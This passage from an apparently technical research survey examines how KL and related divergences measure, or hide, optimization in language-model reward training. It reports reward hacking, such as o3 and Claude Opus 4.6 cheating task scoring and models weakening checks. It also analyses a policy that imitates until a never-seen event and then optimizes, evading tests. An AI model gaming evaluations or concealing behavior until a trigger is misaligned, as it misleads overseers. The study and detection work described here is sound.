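Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the proxy is normally distributed under the reference. A 0.5-quantilizer has a chi-squared of 1 and a proxy gain of 0.80, so its true reward must rise by at least 0.25 standard deviations. A 0.1-quantilizer has a chi-squared of 9 and a proxy gain of 1.76, which puts the bound just below zero, so improvement is not guaranteed. Unlike Taylor's proof, this proof allows the proxy to leave out benefits as well as harms. It requires the developer to know the correlation and the true reward to have a finite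 variance under the reference.

In tasks with many steps, Laidlaw and colleagues apply the divergence to the states a policy reaches together with the actions it takes there, because small differences in actions can add up to very different states. In their simulation of insulin control for diabetes patients, giving slightly too little insulin at each step is close to the reference's actions, but over time it takes the patient's glucose far outside the healthy range. They compared penalties on five tasks, using the best penalty strength for each method. The table gives the median true reward over five runs, with the traffic and glucose rewards in thousands. Higher is better.

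| Task | Reference | No penalty | KL on actions | Chi-squared on actions | KL on states and actions | Chi-squared on states and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.29 | −1.25 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic policy | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −12.29 | −11.73 | −11.17 |
| Glucose control | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −74.8 | −48.9 | −47.6 |
| Watering tomatoes in a simple grid world | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 6.24 | 6.86 | 9.17 |
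| Language model with a learned reward | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 | same as on actions | same as on actions |

Every penalty prevented most of the damage. In glucose control, including states in the penalty mattered far more than replacing KL with chi-squared. For the language model, chi-squared did better than KL by 0.13, but the standard deviation across runs was 0.27 for KL and 0.07 for chi-squared. When Laidlaw and colleagues penalized only the states in the pandemic task, KL did better than chi-squared. Chi-squared's advantage is much clearer in theory than in these experiments, perhaps because training didn't find the rare, extreme actions it protects against.

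Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, reach chi-squared from a different problem, learning a reward from too little data. In their example, a reference chooses a decent action half the time and each of two risky actions with probability 1/(2*n*). One risky action is excellent and the other is worthless, but a dataset of *n* comparisons may well contain neither, so the learned reward may swap their values. When this happens, with *n* = 1,000, rewards between 0 and 1, and β = 0.05, the KL-penalized policy takes the worthless action 96 per cent of the time. Adding a chi-squared penalty of the same strength cuts that to about 0.5 per cent, and the policy takes the decent action nearly every time. Raising β protects the KL-penalized policy from the worthless action but keeps it from concentrating on the decent one.

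The difference comes from how quickly the density ratio can grow under each penalty. Huang and colleagues show that, with rewards between 0 and 1, the largest ratio at the optimum is around 1 + 1/β with the chi-squared term, compared with up to e^(1/β) under KL alone. At β = 0.1, these values are about 11 and 22,000.

Zhang and colleagues extend the theory to heavy-tailed rewards whose tails fall off more slowly than an exponential but faster than any power of the reward. They prove that, for these rewards, a limit on a Rényi divergence of order above 1 also limits the average reward, whereas a KL limit does not. The result doesn't cover the repair times that exceed *t* hours with probability 1/*t*², because their tail falls off too slowly. In experiments that included artificially heavy-tailed rewards and token sequences designed to attack the reward model, higher-order penalties kept the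 proxy reward closer to the score from a better reward model, which stood in for the true reward.

These stricter divergences are easier to limit than to measure. A developer can cap the density ratios directly, as Prinster and colleagues do, but an experimenter testing a finished policy has only samples of its outputs. Suppose that once in a million attempts the policy takes an action with probability 10^-30 under the reference distribution. Its chi-squared divergence is then about 10^18, but 10,000 samples have a 99 per cent chance of missing the action, in which case the estimate would be close to zero. If none of the 10,000 outputs has a density ratio above 100, the experimenter can conclude with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 3 in 10,000 of the policy's outputs have a ratio that high. Taylor's guarantee at *q* = 0.01 would require that no output does.

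## Averages that hide optimization on few tokens or rare inputs

KL divergence averages over a policy's outputs, so a rare extreme action barely raises it. Researchers usually average it further, over the tokens in a text and over the prompts in a test set. A policy can therefore optimize very hard at a few points in a text, or on a few kinds of prompt, and still have a tiny average. A reported divergence may refer to any of four levels:

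- **Per token:** the KL between the policy's and the reference's probabilities for the next token, given the same text so far.
- **Per episode:** the sum of the per-token values along one complete answer or, for an agent, one complete attempt at a task.
- **Per input:** the average episode total over the answers the policy gives to one prompt. This equals the KL between the two models' distributions over whole answers to that prompt.
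- **Over all inputs:** the average of the per-input values, weighted by how often each prompt occurs in the test set.

Suppose a policy behaves exactly like the reference on 9,999 prompts out of 10,000 and has a KL of 50 nats on the other one. Its average KL is 0.005 nats per prompt, or 0.00001 nats per token if answers are 500 tokens long. Yet 50 nats is enough for the policy to always answer that one prompt with a response the reference would give once in 5 × 10^21 attempts. A policy with a KL of 0.005 nats on every prompt has the same average, but it could raise the probability of a one-in-a-million answer to about 1 in 1,150 at most.

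The average also depends on the mix of prompts in the test set. If the unusual prompt came up ten times as often, the same policy would average 0.05 nats. Averaging dilutes tail bits in the same way, so 20 extra bits on one prompt in 10,000 add 0.002 bits to the mean.

### Imitating until something new happens

A limit on the total over an agent's whole life, unlike a limit on the average per token, can't be diluted by adding more tokens. But Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) prove in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that even a fairly small lifetime total can allow nearly unrestrained optimization.

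In this setting, an agent maximizes an imperfect reward while a limit on KL keeps it close to a base policy. The base policy is an idealized imitator of people whom the designers trust to avoid certain bad outcomes. It considers every program that could predict those people's actions, gives each one a starting weight that halves for every extra bit of code, and updates the weights as it observes the people. No real computer could run this method, called Solomonoff induction, but it serves as a model of very careful and open-minded prediction.

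The theorem concerns an event that has never happened before. When it happens, some policy gets as close as one likes to the best achievable reward (as the base policy's own predictions estimate it), at a limited cost in KL. Measured in bits, the KL from then on is less than Δ, the combined length of four pieces of code: the reward function, a test for whether the event has happened, a number that sets the target reward, and a small fixed amount for the search procedure. The proof runs as follows:

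1. Take any program in the base policy's mixture and modify it, so that it makes the same predictions until the event happens and follows the near-optimal policy afterward. This adds at most Δ bits of code.
2. The modified program therefore starts with at least 2^−Δ times the original's weight.
3. Until the event happens, the two programs make identical predictions, so no amount of data about the people can change the ratio between their weights.
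4. The same is true of every program in the mixture. When the event happens, programs that now follow the near-optimal policy hold at least 2^−Δ of the total weight.
5. The base policy therefore gives every later sequence of actions at least 2^−Δ times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The logarithm of the density ratio never exceeds Δ bits, however long the sequence, so the KL can't either.

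If Δ is 30 bits, the agent needs about 21 nats, which averages 0.00002 nats per action over a million later actions. An agent whose task isn't urgent can keep its entire allowance until the event, because imitating the base policy uses none of it.

Here no density ratio exceeds 2^30, unlike in the previous section, where a small KL hid a huge density ratio. The quantilizer guarantee for *q* = 2^−30 therefore holds, but it is worthless because the base policy gives the near-optimal behavior at least about a one-in-a-billion chance, even if the people it imitates would never behave that way.

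The problem arises because the imitator differs from the people it imitates. Suppose the people never take some action, but the imitator takes it 1 per cent of the time because of its uncertainty. The people's KL from the imitator is only 0.01 nats. A policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero KL from the imitator but infinite KL from the people.

More data about the people helps very little. As data accumulates, the simplest events have already happened, so the test for the event gets longer, while the length of the reward function stays the same. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this to self-driving cars, which still meet unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

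They also show that replacing KL with total variation distance, which adds up the differences in probability, would be worse. Under that limit, only reward-optimal actions become more likely, even when the base policy copies the trusted people perfectly. They propose a more cautious imitator, which gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently credible program gives it and, with the remaining probability, asks a person for help. If an accurate model of the people is among the credible programs, a KL limit relative to this imitator is at least as strict as one relative to the people themselves.

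### A teacher that stops talking

Cohen and colleagues also tested part of this argument on Mixtral, an open language model. Mixtral's base model played a student, and a trained agent played the teacher. A separate sentiment model scored each of the student's replies from 0 to 1 for how positive it was, and the agent received that score as its reward. The same base model was the agent's reference, and each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

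They first tried the usual fixed penalty per token. Once the agent found a rewarding enough strategy, the penalty no longer mattered, and when they raised it far enough to matter, the agent never started learning. They then built a network whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a set budget of 10 or 20 nats. They trained three agents with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and discarded one of the four because it got much less reward than the others.

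The 20-nat agents learned to send empty messages. An empty message from the teacher led to an empty reply, which the sentiment model rated as neutral, for a reward of 0.5. Short turns also left room for more replies, and so for more rewards. The agents used much of their budget in the first few turns and little afterward, since the base model readily continues a simple pattern already in the text. They also fit in more turns by switching from double to single spacing, which again used budget roughly only once. The 10-nat agents didn't have enough budget to switch spacing or guarantee empty replies, but they used almost all of it to move toward the same behavior, with moderate success.

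The agents' conversations were also worse in GPT-3.5-turbo's judgment. Comparing pairs of transcripts, it rated the base model's better than the 10-nat agents' 85 per cent of the time and better than the 20-nat agents' 89 per cent of the time. It judged the base model's transcripts more complex or unpredictable than the 20-nat agents' in 96 per cent of pairs.

Cohen and colleagues then doubled the length to 512 tokens and kept the total KL budget the same, which halved the KL per token. The share of empty messages stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, because more of the conversation came after the switch. Judging by the KL per token, the agents should have behaved more like the base model. The paper therefore advises developers to think in terms of total KL.

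The paper concedes that the experiment leaves much of the theorem untested. Mixtral isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and both the model and the training process are too weak to show the predicted failure in full. Silence is probably the best strategy for this reward, but its simplicity doesn't come from its being optimal, so the experiment doesn't confirm that near-optimal policies tend to be simple. No agent waited for a new event before changing its behavior. The cautious imitator remains untested because nobody knows a practical way to approximate it.

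### Few changed tokens, most of the gain

The changes are also concentrated in ordinary reward training. *Sparse but Critical* (Meng, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Alibaba's Qwen team, compared the base model Qwen2.5-32B with two versions trained by RLVR. One was trained with DAPO, which has no KL penalty and allows larger increases in a token's probability, and the other with SimpleRL, which is more restrictive. The study took each trained model's answers to problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and compared that model's next-token probabilities with the base model's at every position.

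They used Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is the average of the two distributions' KL divergences from their midpoint. Unlike KL, it is the same in both directions and has a maximum of about 0.69 nats. The divergence was near zero at more than 83 per cent of positions under DAPO and more than 98 per cent under SimpleRL. Larger divergences were most common near the start of an answer, with a smaller rise near the end.

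To test whether these few positions mattered, the researchers let one model write the answer and switched to the other wherever the divergence passed a threshold. The table gives the average number of tokens per answer that changed, and the resulting accuracy.

| Training method and test | Trained model's tokens put into the base model's answers | Accuracy | Base model's tokens put into the trained model's answers | Accuracy |
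|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleRL, AIME 2024 | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% → over 25% | 29 (5%) | 25.5% → under 8.3% |
| SimpleRL, AIME 2025 | 13 (1.5%) | 5.3% → over 14% | 31 (4.7%) | 12.7% → under 4% |
| DAPO, AIME 2024 | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% → over 44% | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% → under 8.5% |
| DAPO, AIME 2025 | 230 (6.5%) | 5% → over 33% | 181 (9.9%) | 32% → under 4.5% |

Accuracy changed gradually as the number of swaps rose, so no single decision accounted for the gain. The base model's substitute tokens mostly looked reasonable to a human reader, yet about 30 of them per answer were enough to erase SimpleRL's gain. The trained model had to run at every step to determine where the swaps should go, so these results don't mean that the base model needs only 38 hints.

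Most of the changed choices were already plausible under the base model. At positions with a divergence above 0.1, the trained model's most likely token was among the base model's top three more than 80 per cent of the time under DAPO and more than 90 per cent under SimpleRL. The base model gave that token a probability below 0.01 at only about 5 per cent of these positions under DAPO, and at almost none under SimpleRL. These are probabilities of single tokens, not tail probabilities of scored answers. Meng and colleagues add that the rare promotions of unlikely tokens may still matter, since the stronger models had more of them.

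Supervised tuning trains a model to copy example answers. Tuning the same base model this way on 42,000 examples spread the divergence more widely through the answers than DAPO did, substantially changed more positions, and more often favored tokens to which the base model had assigned low probability. An average divergence would rank the supervised model as further from the reference than the DAPO model, although the supervised model learned by imitation, without a reward.

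RLVR changes few tokens, but the swapping results clearly favor the reading that these changes account for the gain in accuracy. How strong the optimization looks depends on whether one measures it per token, over the exact text, or by whether the answer is correct. If the base model gave each of the 38 changed tokens a probability of one in five, and the trained model always chose them, the total would be 61 nats. The base model would make that exact series of choices about once in 4 × 10^26 attempts, a change in the policy that the per-token average understates. But the total overstates how hard a correct answer was to reach, because the base model already gets 8 per cent of the problems right by other routes.

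The study can't supply the actual totals, because Jensen–Shannon divergence is at most 0.69 nats, even at a position where the KL is 50 nats. The concentration did grow during training, though. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the 95th and 99th percentiles of divergence rose faster than the lower percentiles. A stricter limit on upward changes in probability left fewer positions changed but raised the divergence at the most extreme ones.

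### Exploits that cluster on certain tasks

Averaging over inputs can hide serious behavior such as cheating. METR counted how often o3, a 2025 reasoning model from OpenAI, tried to cheat the scoring instead of doing the task. It did so in 0.7 per cent of runs on HCAST, a large suite of software tasks. On RE-Bench, a suite of AI research tasks, the rate was about 30 per cent, more than 43 times as high, and on one RE-Bench task o3 eventually cheated in every run.

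METR suggests that the difference may arise because RE-Bench showed the model the entire scoring function. The RE-Bench tasks may also have been harder, and they used different supporting software. On one RE-Bench task, instructions made little difference. o3 planned to cheat in 80 per cent of 20 attempts with the original prompt, and in the same share when the prompt asked it not to cheat. When asked to use only methods the task's designer had probably intended, it planned to cheat in 95 per cent, though with 20 attempts an increase this small could be chance.

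These cheating rates set a minimum for the KL divergence, because grouping outputs into "cheats" and "doesn't cheat" can only lower the KL. If the base model cheats in 1 per cent of runs on both suites, a policy that cheats in 30 per cent of RE-Bench runs has a KL of at least 0.78 nats there, while the minimum from its HCAST rate would be only 0.0005. In a test set with ten HCAST runs for each RE-Bench run, the average minimum would be 0.07 nats, which describes neither suite. On the task where the policy always cheats, the minimum would be 4.6 nats.

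*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a survey for MIRI, describes the same unevenness in newer models. METR found that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 tried to cheat in about 80 per cent of attempts on an early version of one set of tasks. A separate benchmark found that models which don't cheat on standard tasks may start cheating again on harder versions. In a study of real coding conversations, nearly 2 per cent contained severe cases of models overstating their success or weakening the checks on their work. These studies used different definitions and methods, so their rates aren't directly comparable, but a low rate on one kind of task is poor evidence about the rate on another.

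Where researchers find cheating also depends on how they look for it. On RE-Bench, METR inspected runs with unusually high scores, which is much like searching by tail bits. This missed many failed cheating attempts, which METR found only by reading every run of the affected tasks. On HCAST, cheating runs don't stand out by score because no score can exceed 1 and many tasks are pass-or-fail, so METR had another language model read the transcripts. When METR tried both methods on the same runs from an older model, both found two cases, the score search missed two others, and the language model missed one.

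### Statistics that reveal concentration

An experimenter who already has the policy's answers can estimate episode totals without generating more text. Running the reference over each answer gives the reference's next-token probabilities, and summing the KL between policy and reference at each position estimates the total for that prompt. One answer per prompt gives an unbiased estimate, but a precise figure for a single prompt takes more answers. It also helps to report the share of the total that comes from the 1 per cent of tokens with the highest KL, because an average can't distinguish a small change everywhere from a large change in a few places.

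Finding rare prompts takes a large sample. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers the unusual behavior, a random test set of 10,000 prompts has a 37 per cent chance of containing none, and the policy's average KL will then appear to be zero. Reducing that chance to 5 per cent takes about 30,000 prompts. Estimating upper quantiles also takes many prompts. Only ten of 1,000 prompts lie above the 99th percentile, and getting ten above the 99.99th takes 100,000.

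The largest episode total in a sample is the easiest warning sign to calculate, but it tends to grow with the number of prompts tested, *N*, so it means little unless *N* is also reported. If no total exceeds a given level, the same 3/*N* bound as for reference samples applies to the share of prompts that would exceed it. The maximum should use KL or the log density ratio, because a capped measure such as Jensen–Shannon divergence would hide the extreme values it is meant to find.

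Sampling by class of input needs far fewer runs when the experimenter can guess which classes matter. With cheating rates like o3's, 20 runs from each of METR's two suites would almost always include some cheating on RE-Bench and usually none on HCAST. Reasonable classes to separate include tasks with visible scoring code, tasks too hard for the model to solve honestly, and unusually long tasks. The experimenter should report each class's results separately, since combining them would again dilute cheating concentrated in one class.

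None of these statistics would expose a policy like the one in Cohen and colleagues' theorem before its behavior changed. Its divergence is exactly zero until an event occurs that has never occurred before, and a test set drawn from past inputs can't contain such an event. An experimenter can test the policy in invented situations, but can't know whether they include the event that triggers the change.

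## Divergence that comes from style rather than goal pursuit

KL divergence counts every change in a policy's outputs, including changes that don't affect the score, such as a chat model greeting every user. An exact formula splits the divergence into a part that changes the scores and a part that doesn't.

### Splitting KL by score

Write *P(s)* for the probability that the policy's output has score *s*, and *P(a|s)* for the probability that the output is *a*, given that its score is *s*. Define *R(s)* and *R(a|s)* in the same way for the reference. Then

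KL = Σ *P(s)* ln(*P(s)* / *R(s)*) + Σ *P(s)* × KL(*P(a|s)*, *R(a|s)*)

where both sums run over the scores. The first sum, the score part, is the divergence between the two distributions of scores. The second, the style part, is the average divergence among outputs with equal scores. "Style" is a loose name, since this part covers tone, format, length and any other change that the score ignores.

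Each output has exactly one score, so *P(a)* = *P(s)* × *P(a|s)*, and the same holds for the reference. The density ratio of an output is therefore the ratio for its score times the ratio for the output given that score. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and averaging over the policy's outputs gives the two parts of the divergence.

This is a case of the chain rule for KL, which *On a probabilistic approach to synthesize control policies from example datasets* (2020) states for any pair of variables. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives the same split for answers that a checker marks right or wrong, but uses the opposite direction of KL, which averages over the reference's outputs.

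Neither part can be negative, so the score part is the smallest KL that any policy with the same distribution of scores could have. A policy reaches that minimum when its density ratio is the same for all outputs with the same score. Best-of-*n* does this, because its density ratio depends only on the share of reference outputs that score lower. Ties for best don't change this if they are broken at random, because the chosen output is still distributed like reference outputs with that score.

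The ideal KL-penalized policy also reaches the minimum, because its density ratio depends only on the reward. The style part is zero for both policies if the experimenter measures with the score they optimized. If a reward model picked the best of 16 answers and the experimenter scored them for correctness instead, some of the divergence caused by that selection would be counted as style.

An experimenter can estimate the split by computing the total KL from log-probabilities, estimating the score part from the two models' score distributions, and subtracting it to get the style part. Scores with many possible values must first be grouped into bands. Banding can lower the true score part but never raise it, so some optimization may be counted as style. Having too few samples per band pushes the estimate of the score part up.

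### A greeting and bullet points

Suppose a base model opens one answer in 1,000 with a particular greeting, and one in ten of those answers uses bullet points. A tuned model always does both, and otherwise writes what the base model would write in that format. Answers are scored on factual accuracy, which in this example is unrelated to greetings or bullet points.

Every answer the tuned model gives is 10,000 times as likely as under the base model, so its KL is ln 10,000, or 9.2 nats. All of this divergence comes from style, and the tuned model's answers average 1.44 tail bits, the same as the base model's. Best-of-*n* sampling also has a KL of 9.2 nats when *n* is about 27,000, but its answers average 15.6 tail bits. Using KL to measure optimization strength would therefore rate these two policies as equal.

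Suppose the developer also draws four answers in the new format and keeps the most accurate. This adds 0.64 nats to the KL, all in the score part, and raises the average to 3 tail bits. The total KL becomes 9.85 nats, of which less than 7 per cent comes from selecting for accuracy.

A large style part doesn't show that a policy is safe, though. If a coding model put the same hidden flaw into every program without changing how fast the programs run, the flaw would also add to the style part, and Taylor's guarantee would fail just as badly.

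### Which words change after pretraining

Much real post-training resembles the greeting. *LIMA* (2023) proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which is that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and later tuning teaches it which formats to use with people.

*The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) tested this token by token. Tuned models answered 1,000 queries, always choosing the most likely next token, and Lin and colleagues looked up how the base model ranked each chosen token after the same text. With Llama 2, the base model also ranked 77.7 per cent of the tokens first. In each of three pairs of models, only 5 to 7 per cent of tokens were "shifted", meaning that the base model ranked them below third. These were mostly words such as "However", "Here", "To" and "Thank", while words that carried the facts of an answer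 were mostly not shifted. The KL divergence per token was highest at the start of an answer and fell as the answer went on.

Ranks understate the change in probabilities. If the base model gives its first choice a probability of 0.3 and the tuned model gives the same token 0.99, the token counts as unshifted but adds at least 1.1 nats to the KL. Some tokens that Lin and colleagues class as stylistic, such as "cannot" and "sorry", also matter a lot, because a refusal determines whether the user gets an answer and would affect a safety score.

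In *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment*, Chen, Perin and colleagues (2025) defined style as what a model can learn through a very limited change to its network. They froze all but the last layer of a Llama 2 base model and trained that layer, which turns the network's internal state into next-token probabilities, to match the chat model.

| Test | Model size | Base model | Base model with new last layer | Chat model |
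|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 7 billion | 3.7% | 14.0% | 23.0% |
| Grade-school mathematics, correct | 13 billion | 6.6% | 22.6% | 32.4% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 7 billion | 34% | 66% | 68% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative | 13 billion | 23% | 55% | 71% |
| Harmful requests, unsafe answers | 7 billion | 66% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful requests, unsafe answers | 13 billion | 80% | 0% | 0% |

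The new layer removed nearly all the KL divergence from the chat model over roughly the first ten tokens, but much less later on. In one example it copied the chat model's step-by-step layout but wrongly added 204, 160 and 330 to get 894. On average, the layout still accounts for about 58 per cent of the gain in mathematics. A change of format can therefore raise the score, in which case some of its KL belongs in the score part.

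Others dispute how far the hypothesis goes. Lin and colleagues had also found that, on their own test, a prompt with three well-styled examples made base models about as good as tuned ones. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, tried the same prompt on MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10. The base Llama-2-70B scored almost as high as its tuned version (7.11 against 7.20), but the base Llama-3-70B scored much lower (6.40 against 8.74). Most of the shortfall came in the second turn, for which the prompt had no examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) found that performance keeps improving with more tuning examples, and attributes the gains mainly to better reasoning.

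Reasoning models fit the hypothesis less well. *What makes Reasoning Models Different?* (Li, Yang et al., 2025) applied Lin's method to a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and found that the most frequent shifted words were again stylistic, such as "wait", "perhaps" and "alternatively". But the share of tokens on which it disagreed with a 1.5-billion-parameter instruct model fell to about 0.2, then rose to about 0.3 and stayed there. The two models differ in size as well as training, but size probably isn't the main cause, because a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model disagreed with the large one much less. The disagreement was concentrated in the first few words of each sentence.

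Two studies found more signs that small changes can have large effects. In *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2026), a small instruct model supplied a single word whenever a much larger base model's next-word prediction was uncertain, and this was enough to narrow the base model's outputs to a range typical of tuned models. *The Imitation Game* (2026) repeated Lin's procedure and found smaller shifts after reinforcement learning than after supervised tuning. The Qwen team found the same pattern with a different measure.

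### Length

Length is the easiest of these features to measure. Singhal, Xu and colleagues (*A Long Way to Go*, 2023) trained language models against reward models on three sets of human or synthetic preferences. To find how much of the reward gain would remain if length had not changed, they sorted answers into bands 20 tokens wide and calculated how much the reward rose within each band. They also trained models on a reward that measured only how close an answer came to a target length. For the win rates in the table, a panel of simulated raters compared the trained models' answers with those of the model before reward training.

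| Preference data | Average length before and after, in tokens | Reward gain not due to length | Win rate with the reward model | Win rate with the length-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers to questions (WebGPT) | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions (Stack) | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversation (RLCD) | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

Stack probably depended less on length because its answers were already near the length limit.

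The chain rule can split the divergence first by length and then by score, which gives three parts: the divergence between the two distributions of lengths, the average divergence in scores among answers of equal length, and the remaining divergence. On the WebGPT data, the second part was probably small. Without the split by length, an experimenter who used the reward model as the score would count most of the lengthening as optimization, and one who used factual accuracy might count nearly all of it as style.

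On WebGPT, the model trained only on length gave answers averaging 118 tokens, only slightly longer than before training, but won 56 per cent of comparisons. Keeping the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48 per cent, so training on length must have changed something else too. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty ruled out padding and repetition, so the model could reach the target length only by writing more descriptive answers. Without the penalty, the win rate was 53 per cent.

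### Sharpening raises scores without a reward

Differences in style raise KL, so it overstates optimization. Sharpening a model, which means making it choose its own most likely outputs more often, causes a different error because it raises the score even though nobody optimized for the score.

*Reasoning with Sampling* (Karan and Du, 2025) sharpens a base model by sampling from the power distribution, which raises the probability of every whole answer to a power α and rescales the results to sum to 1. Suppose a base model gives one answer to a problem 40 per cent of the time and six others 10 per cent each. With α = 4, the first answer's weight is 0.4^4, or 0.0256, and the others total 0.0006, so the sharpened model gives the first answer 98 per cent of the time. If that answer is correct, sharpening raises the average from 0.53 to 1.29 tail bits, with a KL of 0.8 nats, all of it in the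 score part. By either measure, the sharpened model looks like a policy that pursues correct answers. If one of the other six is correct instead, sharpening lowers the success rate from 10 per cent to 0.4 per cent.

Nobody can compute the power distribution over all possible texts, so Karan and Du approximate it. They repeatedly pick a random point in a draft answer, rewrite everything after it, and accept or reject the new version based on how likely it is under the base model. Lowering the temperature also sharpens the distribution and takes less compute, but it works on one token at a time and ignores how likely the rest of the answer will be.

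On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved 49.6 per cent with ordinary sampling, 69.0 per cent at low temperature, 74.8 per cent with power sampling and 78.5 per cent after RLVR. Power sampling thus achieved 87 per cent of the gain from reward training without using a reward, and low temperature alone achieved 67 per cent. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, power sampling solved 57.3 per cent, while the RLVR model, which had trained on mathematics, solved 53.7 per cent. Power sampling also generated nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling. In *Sample Where You Struggle*, Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) reached similar accuracy up to 12.6 times faster by rewriting mainly from points where the base model was uncertain.

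Sharpening optimizes for likelihood under the base model. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves that the power distribution is the ideal KL-penalized policy when the reward is the base model's log-probability for the answer. If likelihood is the score, none of sharpening's divergence from the base model counts as style. Sharpening makes correct answers more common only to the extent that the base model already tends to give them high probability.

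Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling When Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, questioned whether the accuracy gains come from the power distribution itself. They found that the sampling methods don't converge to it with realistic amounts of computation, and behave more like a search for likely answers. A later method of this kind raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on MATH500 from 39.0 to 70.6 per cent. A simple alternative, which ran 16 low-temperature answers in parallel and repeatedly copied the four most likely so far, reached 70.0 per cent.

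Talwar and colleagues then trained models to match the power distribution directly. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct improved from 73.1 to 78.4 per cent on MATH500, but the base model began giving extremely short answers, since a shorter text usually has a higher probability. The approximate methods had avoided this because they never got close to the power distribution. Answers were limited to 1,564 tokens, so the results may not carry over to models that reason at length.

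Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, compared power sampling with reward training on harder problems, with a limit of 8,192 tokens. On MATH-500, power sampling added 2.4 to 3.5 percentage points for three base models. These gains are far smaller than Karan and Du's 25 points, partly because the baseline was sampling at a temperature of 0.6, which already sharpens the distribution. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, power sampling gave no consistent gain, and the share of answers that never reached a conclusion rose from 12.2 to 22.4 per cent.

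Their experiments also help separate sharpening from reward training. Qwen3-4B-Base solved 10.00 per cent of 120 AIME problems per attempt, and its RLVR version solved 19.32 per cent. As in the Qwen team's swapping experiment, the researchers put some of the RLVR model's tokens into the base model's answers, this time wherever the two models' first choices differed. Doing this at about 4 per cent of positions recovered 90.5 per cent of the gain.

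The RLVR model nearly always begins with "Alright", and forcing the base model to do the same recovered 35 per cent of the gain alone. With that opening, using the base model's most likely token wherever the two models disagreed gave 14.74 per cent, compared with 18.44 per cent using the RLVR model's tokens. Sharpening, in the sense of always using the base model's most likely token, therefore accounted for only a small part of the gain beyond the opening word.

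The two parts of KL can be very unequal even when a change of style helps, as with the forced "Alright". If the base model began one answer in 100 with that word, always starting with it would produce a KL of 4.6 nats. If this raised the success rate from 10.00 to 13.23 per cent on every problem, the score part would be only 0.005 nats of that total. The split assigns KL according to the scores of whole answers, so it can't show which tokens caused the improvement.

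Problems where the base model's most frequent answer is wrong are a better test of sharpening. Sharpening makes the correct answer rarer on these problems, while training on correctness should make it more common. An experimenter can find them by sampling the base model many times and comparing its most frequent answer with the true one. A policy that improves only on problems where the base model's most frequent answer was already right may just be a sharpened copy of the base model.

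### When raters reward the style

One could object that style is itself goal pursuit if raters like it. A model that learned to write long answers because they earn approval is optimizing for approval, and classifying the change as style would hide this.

The objection is right that the split depends entirely on the score. In the WebGPT data, the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, so if that reward were used as the score, much of the divergence from longer answers would move to the score part. An experimenter should therefore compute the split for the reward used in training as well as for the score of interest. Even then, the experimenter can't tell from the result whether the model adapts its format to win approval or has picked up a fixed habit.

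A developer could test whether training selected a style by training three copies of one model with rewards that differ only in whether they favour bullet points, ignore them or penalize them. Bullet points that appear in all three copies are a by-product of training, while bullet point use that changes with the reward is a result of optimization. Singhal and colleagues ran something close to this by adding a length penalty to the reward. On the conversation data, answers grew by 13 tokens instead of 35, so most of the growth depended on the reward. The remaining 13 tokens are ambiguous because the reward model still favoured length. On the other two datasets, training with the penalty failed to raise the reward.

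Distinguishing a stylistic habit from the pursuit of high marks requires a test on the finished model. The experimenter tells the model, as a fact about its reader, that the reader gives lower marks to lists. A model with a fixed habit would keep using lists, while one pursuing high marks would drop them and would also adopt formats it had never used in training, such as exactly four paragraphs, if the reader rewarded them. The experimenter should also ask the model which of two answers the reader would mark higher, to check that it understood. A helpful model might treat the remark as a polite request, so the comparison needs a second model, tuned on example answers without reward training. Only adaptation beyond the second model's would count as evidence that the reward-trained model pursues the marks.

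## How the choice of score moves an action in the tail

Answers can be ranked against the reference distribution only after someone chooses a score. The ideal score would be the policy's own objective, but that is usually unknown. Developers know which reward they trained on, but the trained model may not pursue it, so ranking its answers by that reward tests a guess about its goal.

Suppose a user asks for a program that merges overlapping calendar bookings. An experimenter draws 10,000 answers from the base model and ranks four new answers among them, once by a reward model's score and once by the number of tests passed. An experienced programmer also compares each new answer with 200 of the base model's. The table shows the share of reference answers that do at least as well as each new answer, with the tail bits in brackets. All the figures are invented.

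| Answer | Reward model | Tests passed | Human judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and polished, but wrong for bookings that cross midnight | 0.1% (10.0) | 80% (0.3) | 60% (0.7) |
| Short and correct, with no explanation | 70% (0.5) | 30% (1.7) | 15% (2.7) |
| Recognizes the test inputs and returns stored results | 40% (1.3) | 30% (1.7) | 99% (0.0) |
| Correct, clear, and handles cases that the tests leave out | 5% (4.3) | 30% (1.7) | 1% (6.6) |

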